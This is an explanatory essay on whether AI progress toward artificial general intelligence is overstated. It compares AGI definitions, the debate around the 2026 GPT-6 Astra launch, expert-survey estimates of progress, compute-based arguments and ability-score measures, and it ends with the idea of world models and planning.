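# Is AI progress overstated relative to the distance left to artificial general intelligence?

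## Fix what counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, unlike a chess engine or a spam filter, which does one job. Few researchers doubt that AI systems have improved quickly, but there is disagreement about how near AGI is as a result. The disagreement intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Some researchers think that progress looks larger than it is, because general intelligence requires an ability that current programs lack.

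The claim that AI progress is overstated compares the progress made with the distance left, and it can be true because people overestimate the first or underestimate the second. Suppose someone reckons that AI has covered 80 units of a 100-unit road. If half of those 80 units are test scores that do not carry over to real tasks, AI has covered only 40% of the road. If all 80 units are real but the road is 200 units long, the share is also 40%. The two mistakes call for different evidence. People can detect inflated progress by comparing test scores with actual work, and an underestimated distance by asking what AGI would require. They can also overestimate the distance. Some people in the industry do describe progress as a fraction of the way to AGI. R&D World, a trade magazine, quoted Brockman before Astra's release as saying "basically 70 to 80% there".

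Sceptics argue that general intelligence requires simulating a world, which means keeping track of its state, working out what an action would change, and choosing on that basis. They say current programs cannot do this, so gains in other areas, such as exam results, fluent prose or code, bring AGI little nearer. Their conclusion also assumes that the missing ability will not emerge as a by-product of other progress and that no other ability can substitute for it.

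The counterpoint is that comparing machines with people skill by skill makes general intelligence look further away than it is. This method scores a machine on a list of things people do well. The machine loses marks if it gets the same result in a different way, and it gets no credit for abilities beyond the human range. A single weak skill can also keep it below the threshold indefinitely.

### The basic terms

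A large language model is a neural network (a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings) that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to solve tasks. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting text well is demanding because a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world the text describes.

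A cup game illustrates the terms used to discuss simulation. A coin lies under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left cup with the middle one, then the middle cup with the right one. The state is the facts at one moment that determine what can happen next, in this case the coin's position. State tracking means keeping an accurate record of the state through a series of changes, so that the record ends with the coin on the right. A world model is any part of a system that predicts how an action changes the state. Simulation means running that model forward, for instance to find which swaps would return the coin to the left. A language model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, such as "the coin is now in the middle", which researchers call its chain of thought.

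A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model receives and retains and what actions it can take. The harness can greatly affect the score. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves.

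### The finish lines in use

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, recounts that in 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about the field's original ambition. They objected that "artificial intelligence" had come to cover spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and the word that mattered to the group was "general". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but the group did not know this.

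Musser points out that a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but only at arithmetic, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas uses breadth as the only criterion and concludes that AGI arrived with language models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. By that criterion, no distance to AGI remains, so the question of whether progress is overstated relative to it no longer applies.

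Legg himself went on to propose a formal measure. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, such as a maze or a game. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could generate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent scores well only if it copes with many of them. The measure has two drawbacks as a test of whether AI has reached general intelligence. First, nobody can compute K in general, so nobody can compute the score exactly. Second, the formula includes no human benchmark, and no particular value of Υ marks where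 general intelligence begins.

Most other definitions set the threshold by comparison with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests and divides general intelligence into broad abilities, then into narrow ones such as induction or associative memory. This method exposes a model's weak spots, but it is also the clearest example of the skill-by-skill comparison criticized in the counterpoint. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, objects that the paper discounts "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. The post argues that chain of thought looks like such a case, since the model uses reading and writing to make up for weak logic. It adds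 that people might live for a hundred years beside machines that are obviously AGIs but still fail this definition. The hundred years is rhetorical, but the complaint about workarounds is fair, because we don't consider people less intelligent for doing long division on paper.

Other definitions are based on work. The most modest covers only work done at a computer, and a system meets it once it can match most experts at those tasks. In an interview quoted by R&D World, Brockman describes a "floor" at which AI can do almost any intellectual task that involves using a computer. OpenAI's founding charter, as quoted by Business Standard, goes further and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is physical, so on a literal reading a system that only works on a computer could fall short however intelligent it was.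 The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, excludes physical jobs, but its 2026 survey requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

One of the looser economic definitions requires only a single event. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a March 2026 interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed that AGI means a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, replied that the moment was "now", and noted that Fridman had not said the company must last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

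These definitions differ partly in difficulty and partly in how they combine skills, and the second difference matters more. Legg and Hutter add up results, OpenAI's charter requires success on a majority, and the Forecasting Research Institute requires success in every occupation, so a single failure is enough to miss its standard. Current systems are far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, a pattern Brockman himself calls "jagged". A jagged system can do well on a sum and pass on a majority, yet fail the every-occupation rule because of one occupation. The sceptical argument follows the same logic. If all demanding work involves simulating a world, weakness at simulation limits performance on all of that work, and other strengths do not compensate.

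Another definition of intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, which Huxiu lists as the view of François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests. How current models compare with people on this definition depends on whether their training counts. Within the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels. But Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first, and by that standard today's models learn far less efficiently than people do.

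Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, raises a different objection to the human yardstick. He argues that human intelligence is not general either. Evolution fitted people to a limited range of problems, chiefly moving about in the physical world and dealing with one another, and they are poor at many others, such as chess or long calculations, which machines handle easily. In his view, people seem general to themselves because the problems they can think of are mostly ones their brains can handle. The objection is sound against anyone who takes "general" to mean "able to learn anything". It is weaker against a definition that requires only the human range of abilities, since that range exists whether or not one calls it general. It does show that human skills are one specialised bundle among many possible ones, which gives some support to the counterpoint.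 LeCun would not endorse the counterpoint in full, as he is a leading sceptic about language models.

### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026 the dispute reached the journal *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The four authors (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) assume that people have general intelligence and propose to judge machines the way people judge each other, by what they do. No single test settles the matter on this approach. Instead, as Johnson explains in an account for the University of California San Diego, the evidence comes in tiers:

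- a Turing-test tier of basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- an expert tier, with gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- a superhuman tier of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues find that the leading language models already satisfy the conversational and expert tiers. The researchers do not require the superhuman tier, because hardly any human would pass it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces the passage in which they say their conclusion holds "by reasonable standards", and most of the disagreement is about which standards are reasonable.

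*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) is a short reply in the same volume of the journal. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. (Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks for decades.) They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition. Citing mainly Legg and Hutter, they write that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, and that benchmark scores cannot establish this. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train on the tests themselves or on close copies. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman once "passed" a Turing test largely by exploiting its judges' gullibility.

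Their deeper objection is that the same behaviour can come from quite different processes. Psychologists taught pigeons to sort photographs by whether they contained people, and the pigeons could do this even with pictures they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or thin, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models still tended to give a confident verdict.

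The experiment is the strongest part of the reply, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the reply draws. Confidence on thin evidence is a behaviour, so a better test would detect it. The appeal to hidden processes also doesn't fit the historical definition, because Legg and Hutter's formula counts only what an agent achieves. A pigeon that reached its goals in enough environments would score well, whatever its internal processes. The objection about novelty is stronger, because Olympiads and doctoral problems have known formats, and success at them doesn't show how a model would perform in conditions nobody prepared it for. The reply also cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do, and relying on it is awkward when the reply rejects economic definitions of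 AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

Seven months later, the claim came from industry. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said at the launch that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered, in Huxiu's account, that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. The agreement once had a clause that reaching AGI would trigger, but the companies had replaced it with fixed dates by the time Brockman spoke, so the term no longer had any contractual consequence.

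He was more guarded in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would cross most people's threshold. If he had a criterion, it was computer use. Fortune (2026) reports that he saw Astra's ability to operate ordinary software as a possible start of the AGI era. Astra earned 72.6% of the available credit on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of that ability.

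Huang followed on 6 September with a post on X that credited Astra with the achievement and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had trained it on (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Nvidia sells those chips, so his claim carries little independent weight. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The AGI Society, which runs the field's specialist conference and journal, reviewed the evidence on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's Imitation Game, Nilsson's Employment Test and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot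 has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For several of these tests, the society found no evidence about Astra itself. Its entry for the Imitation Game, for example, relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

The society also distinguishes Astra's work from that of OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The result is therefore evidence of OpenAI's research progress but tells us little about Astra. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, a Spanish-language review, reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet justify saying that Astra has reached AGI. The review adds that the lack of a test for an ability does not prove that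 Astra lacks that ability.

Others reached firmer verdicts by using more definite criteria. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, rates Astra an early form of AGI. Its analysts look for learning, collaboration and tool-building, although Diario TI reports that they concede the learning lasts only for one session and the collaboration is still unreliable. Marcus prefers the ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, made at the end of 2024, where eight successes would count as strong evidence of generality. In a comment on Astra preserved in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses the critics of moving the goalposts.

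| Finish line | What a system must do | Where GPT-6 Astra stands |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Handle open-ended requests beyond its direct training | Past it, like the language models of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Perform at expert level in several fields | Past it; earlier models already qualified |
| Forrester | Learn, collaborate and build tools under close supervision | Past it, barely |
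| Computer work | Match most experts at what they do on a computer | Near it in Brockman's view; 72.6% on one benchmark |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unproven; 41.4% on a test of multi-step workflows |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Unproven, and one weak occupation is enough to fail |
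| Marcus and Brundage | Complete eight of ten very hard tasks | None completed, to Marcus's knowledge at the launch |

People with incompatible definitions of AGI will disagree about any system that meets some of those definitions but not others, as Astra does. Their disagreement therefore does not prove that AGI has yet to arrive. Huxiu infers that it does, reasoning that a real arrival would have ended the argument. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test.

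The sceptical argument applies only to the definitions in the lower rows of the table, because AI has already met those in the upper rows. The lower definitions require a system to perform reliably across nearly all intellectual work, where a serious gap in one ability could undermine the others.

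## Put a number on the distance covered

To show that people overstate AI progress relative to the distance left, someone has to estimate what share of the distance AI has covered. Researchers have asked experts for estimates and, more recently, scored AI systems against a list of human abilities. Executives have also quoted percentages without showing how they reached them.

### Hanson's survey of experts

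Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, attended a conference on probabilistic methods in AI in 2012. The talks led him to compare the field with what it had been two decades earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that it had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities in that time, at least in the areas he knew best. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed, and they hadn't noticed progress speeding up either.

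Over the next five years, Hanson asked experts he met at workshops and talks the same question. He asked how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human level. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can redefine a field around the parts that went well.

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and its speed stays the same, the whole distance takes 20/f years, of which 20/f − 20 remain. An answer of 5% means 400 years in all, with 380 remaining, and 10% means 200 years, with 180 remaining. Hanson suspected that 5 to 10% was typical, and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

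The answers varied widely. Thore Husfeldt said that work on explanations people can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance, which leaves at least 3,980 years. Aaron Dollar gave less than 1% for robotic grasping. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing, which leaves 80 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had already passed human level twenty years earlier. Answers also differed within the same subject. Three years after Cardie's answer, Henry Kautz put language at 10%, which more than doubles the time left.

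*Hanson AI Expert Survey*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists each answer with its year. The three reports of steady progress all date from 2012. From 2014 to 2016, four people reported acceleration and two thought progress was slowing. The arithmetic depends on a constant speed, so the later answers support it less well than the early ones.

Hanson still defended the method in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argues that people thinking about a distant, abstract event rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, while researchers who have spent twenty years on particular problems know which ones they failed to solve. He also says that surveys asking directly for dates produce inconsistent answers, because experts expect most people to lose their jobs to computers much later than they expect computers to be able to do nearly everything. He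 defends past rates as a guide only while the field keeps working with similar problems, tools and incentives.

### The same question with other samples

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) converted the answers Hanson collected into years remaining from 2020. Someone who said in 2012 that their field had covered 5% of the distance in 20 years implied a total of 400 years. Subtracting those 20 years and the 8 from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372 years, which is also the median for the whole sample.

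AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Each machine-learning researcher named a subfield and said how long they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the subfield had advanced since they started, as a share of the distance it had left to human-level performance at that time. The results depend heavily on whose answers one counts.

| Sample | Responses | Median years from 2020 to human level |
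|---|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts, asked about a twenty-year period | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Much of the gap between 372 and 36 years seems to come from differences in the respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people who had been in their fields for twenty years, while most of the 2016 respondents had been in theirs for less than ten. Subject probably matters too, since Hanson's sample included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no one in the 2016 survey named. The figure of 142 years is based on eight people, so a few different answers could have changed it a lot.

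Veterans' answers could imply longer waits for two reasons. The first is that progress may have sped up, so newcomers had seen mostly the fast years, while veterans averaged them with slow decades. In that case, the newcomers' rate is the better guide, provided it lasts. The second is that newcomers may overrate the advances they witnessed. The first explanation has some support, since 67% of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

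The survey also contains an oddity that should lower anyone's confidence in it. People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, and people who answered for a narrower subfield implied 44. One would expect the opposite, because a field that reaches human level as a whole should have done so in each of its parts. (The two groups, reported as 69 and 70 people, also add up to more than the 107 usable answers, so some people may appear in both.)

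Both sets of dates assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. That is lenient compared with the definitions compared earlier. If AGI requires success in every field, it arrives only when the slowest field gets there, and Husfeldt's answer would matter more than all the others.

### The computation argument

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that the 372-year result is absurd on its own terms. To extrapolate at the past rate is to assume that business continues as usual, and business as usual in the decades before 2012 included enormous growth in the computing power available to researchers. Xu and Shulman therefore worked out how much computation another 372 years of such growth would supply:

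1. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, as it has in the past, the money available for the largest training run grows by a factor of about 10^5.
2. The price of computation has fallen tenfold about every 7.7 years. In 372 years there is time for 48 such falls, so each dollar buys about 10^48 times as much.
3. Together, the two factors give about 10^53 times more computation.
4. GPT-3, the large language model they took as the frontier of 2020, needed roughly 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The largest training run at the end of the period would therefore use about 10^76.

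They left out the growing share of the economy that goes into AI, which would raise the total further, and they accept that the price trend cannot continue that far. The total is far larger than the computation evolution needed to produce human brains. It also exceeds what ordinary computing hardware could perform, even at the theoretical limit of efficiency, with all the energy the Earth has ever received from the Sun. Evolution produced intelligence without engineers to guide it, so it is hard to believe that engineers would need so much more computation than evolution did.

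The shorter results are more plausible, though Xu and Shulman do not endorse them either. The 2016 veterans' figure of 142 years implies about 10^43 operations, which Xu and Shulman call more arguable but still extremely high. The results of a few decades draw on years when the computation behind the largest models grew about tenfold a year, a rate nobody can afford to sustain for thirty years.

Xu and Shulman conclude that the experts' percentages do not grow in a straight line, and they illustrate this with compound interest. One dollar at 10% a year becomes $10 billion after about 241 years. Measured in dollars, it is 10% of the way there at $1 billion, after 217 years. Someone who assumes that each further tenth will take as long as the first will expect to wait 2,174 years in all, nine times the actual time. Measured in tenfold increases, the dollar is 10% of the way there when it reaches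 $10, after about 24 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives the right answer.

The choice of unit has a similar effect in Hanson's survey. Suppose that each further twenty years multiplied the distance covered by ten. A subfield that stood at 5% would reach 50% after twenty years and 100% about six years later, a wait of 26 years instead of the 380 that a straight line gives. The tenfold rate is invented, but nothing in the survey rules it out, because Hanson didn't ask his experts which unit they had in mind. Xu and Shulman think such estimates rise late and steeply, partly because chimpanzees would probably have seemed to an observer far less than 90% of the way to human intelligence.

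One reply is that computation may not be the bottleneck. If nobody would know how to build AGI even with unlimited computing power, it doesn't matter how much 372 years would supply, and the experts' slow progress may reflect a shortage of ideas. This would defend the long forecast if ideas arrive at a steady rate regardless of hardware. But Hanson can't easily use this defense, because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers try ideas they could not test before. The reply is more consistent with the view that current programs lack the ability to simulate a world. If that ability depends on an undiscovered method, measuring progress in computation will make AGI look closer than it is.

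The argument therefore defeats the straight-line forecast of several centuries but doesn't provide a better estimate. To calculate how much of a logarithmic scale AI has covered, we would need to know whether any amount of computation is enough for AGI and, if so, how much.

### A score built from ten abilities

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, the sceptic from the exchange in *Nature*, tried to replace guesses of this kind with measurements. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, lists ten broad abilities, scores each out of 10, and adds up the scores. A total of 100% means AGI, which the paper defines by the standard of a well-educated adult.

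| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
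| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

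Each ability breaks down into smaller tasks with their own points. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A typical task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the model the day before. People mark the tasks by hand, using the best evidence available at the time, and the paper acknowledges that different graders may arrive at different totals.

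The total rose by 30 points between the two models. Ten points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Seven came from on-the-spot reasoning, the category closest to what sceptics say AI lacks, and six from mathematics. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

Hanson's method also applies to this table. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so AI gained 30 points in 29 months. At that rate the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, until early 2029. But if one extrapolates each ability separately, the three that did not improve never reach human level, however much the others improve, and AGI never arrives.

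*A Definition of AGI* warns that its total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and it would then have a kind of amnesia. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile of scores with the total. It also compares the mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison is hard to reconcile with a formula in which a strong part makes up for a weak one.

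Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes how they combine. He uses the generalised mean:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here each s is the score for one ability, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. In the limit as p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. In Fourati's version, GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (one point more than in the original), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Fourati proposes averaging the overall score across all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

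The idea is reasonable, because a person who could form no new memories would struggle in most jobs whatever their other talents. The exact figures are less convincing. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, and Fourati gets 16% only because he replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny constant. If he had used 1% instead, the result would have been nearly 40%. He also points out that 24% is close to the roughly 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC series. But two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

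*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a more general criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from an established theory that they cannot revise, which protects the list from moving goalposts. But they still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, weight each ability and add up the results, and each decision affects the verdict.

The weighting also makes the score a poor test of the sceptical claim about simulation, because the tasks closest to simulation are spread across three small groups. *A Definition of AGI* treats research on world models as relevant to spotting physically implausible events in video, which is one task in a 4-point group. Remembering one's position in a space belongs to another 4-point group, and planning is worth 1 point. A system that scored zero in all three groups could still score 91%. Sceptics would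 answer that no such system could exist, since the weakness would lower its other scores, but the total can't be used to check whether they are right.

There appears to be no official score for 2026. In August the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, took its scores from the original table. The latest published score is therefore for a model released more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. Astra would presumably score higher, but nobody can say by how much without marking the tasks again, and the memory storage items would matter most.

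One of the co-authors, Adam Khoja, is optimistic about the remaining progress. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) read the score as showing that AI is already halfway there, and they expect the rest to take mostly business-as-usual research and engineering. When the magazine AI Frontiers cross-posted the essay, Khoja added a note that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast, which gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. AI is halfway there in points, but that means half the work is done only if the remaining points are no harder to earn than those already won, and memory storage is a reason to doubt that.

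### Percentages from OpenAI

Brockman has given higher figures. R&D World reports that in the interview where he gave a figure of 70 to 80%, he also predicted a still-jagged AGI within the next couple of years. TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, a repost of a short item from The Verge, quotes him as adding that the models were "smart and capable" but "not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them. If so, part of the missing 20% is adoption. By Astra's launch, he had replaced the percentage with his claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

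Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been vaguer. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, 2026). TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, another repost from The Verge, quotes him in a Forbes profile as saying "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as a spiritual statement, and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Huxiu lists three different answers from three OpenAI executives: by the end of the year, 80%, and a concept that has become spiritual.

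Neither man has published a method, so outsiders cannot check these figures. Hanson's respondents at least had a starting date and a subfield to think about. Brockman gave no starting point or scale, and his 80% could refer to several things. In the same interview he said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, but that is a different measure. A system could do four-fifths of the tasks in every job and still be unable to do any job on its own. Executives see unreleased models, so their impressions carry some information, but they also have a commercial interest in AGI seeming near.

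### The continuum behind the percentages

Marcus objects to the framing. He told an audience at the Royal Society that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so he expects a single architecture to capture only some of them. That casts doubt on any single figure for the distance covered, including the one in the paper he co-wrote.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had objected more broadly to what he called the first-step fallacy, the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards general intelligence since it began, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus thought early researchers had met a break in this supposed continuum when they tried to give machines common sense. His brother Stuart compared them to someone who claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer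 to the moon, and one could calculate the percentage, but it can't get there by climbing because a moon landing takes a rocket.

Melanie Mitchell, who gave Hanson the figure of 5% for analogical reasoning in 2012, later listed four fallacies about AI. The first is to assume that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI. She says this leaves open the question of how to assess actual progress towards general or human-level AI. The same doubt applies to her 5%, because an expert can say how much better programs have become at analogies without knowing whether the same methods will ever reach human level.

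The fallacy gives a reason to distrust percentages, but it does not show that AI's current path will stop short of general intelligence. To show that, one has to identify an obstacle and explain why more of the same will not overcome it. Dreyfus named common sense, which has not held up well as an obstacle. In the Hendrycks table, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both receive full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. A model could answer such easy questions from text without understanding much about bottles. Still, the obstacle has at least shrunk as researchers scaled up language models that nobody designed to overcome it. Today's sceptics name a more specific obstacle, that AI lacks the ability to simulate a world.

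## State why general intelligence might need a simulated world

An inability to simulate a world would count against current programs only if general intelligence requires that ability. The idea that it does is much older than language models, and an early version comes from psychology.

### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by modeling, or imitating, outside events. He used "model" literally, to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the tide will. Craik suspected that the nervous system similarly translates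 outside events into internal symbols, derives new symbols from them, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation.

Mistakes made in a model do little damage. An engineer can design a bridge in their head and know that it will carry a train, instead of building several and seeing which ones collapse. Shipbuilders tested a model of the Queen Mary in a tank for the same reason. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best one and react to situations before they arise. Craik thought animals do this too in a more limited way, for instance when they recognise a danger early enough to avoid it.

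He offered this as a hypothesis and allowed that a mind may also work in other ways. He also warned that every working model breaks down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. His argument shows that models are useful, but we need a further argument to show that general intelligence is impossible without one. That argument is easier to follow once planning is written out in steps.

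### Planning as an algorithm

Let s be the current state and a an action. The transition rule f gives the next state, s′ = f(s, a), and V(s) is a number that says how good a state is. A planner then works as follows:

1. Start from the current state s.
2. Propose a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ.
3. Apply the rule repeatedly to predict the end state: s₁ = f(s, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on up to sₙ.
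4. Compute V(sₙ).
5. Repeat with other sequences, and choose the one whose predicted end state has the highest value.

The rule f is the world model, and step 3 is the simulation.

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table, with C on top of A. The task is to put A on B, so V is 1 if A rests on B and 0 otherwise. A gripper can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can set it down on the table or on another uncovered block. The gripper can't move A onto B yet because C is on top of A. Three other moves would change the arrangement.

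| First move | Resulting state | Possible second moves | Second moves that put A on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | All three blocks are on the table | 6 | 1 |
| C onto B | A is free, but C covers B | 3 | 0 |
| B onto C | A is at the bottom of a tower | 1 | 0 |

None of the three possible first moves puts A on B, so a program that looked only one move ahead would rate them equally. The planner looks two moves ahead, compares ten sequences, and finds the only one that works, which is to move C to the table and then A onto B. It does this without touching a block. It also avoids the mistake of moving C onto B, which would free A but cover B.

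The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, so planners have to concentrate on the promising ones. Errors also build up over longer plans. If f is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a prediction 100 steps ahead has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. A common remedy is to carry out the first action, look at what happened and plan again.

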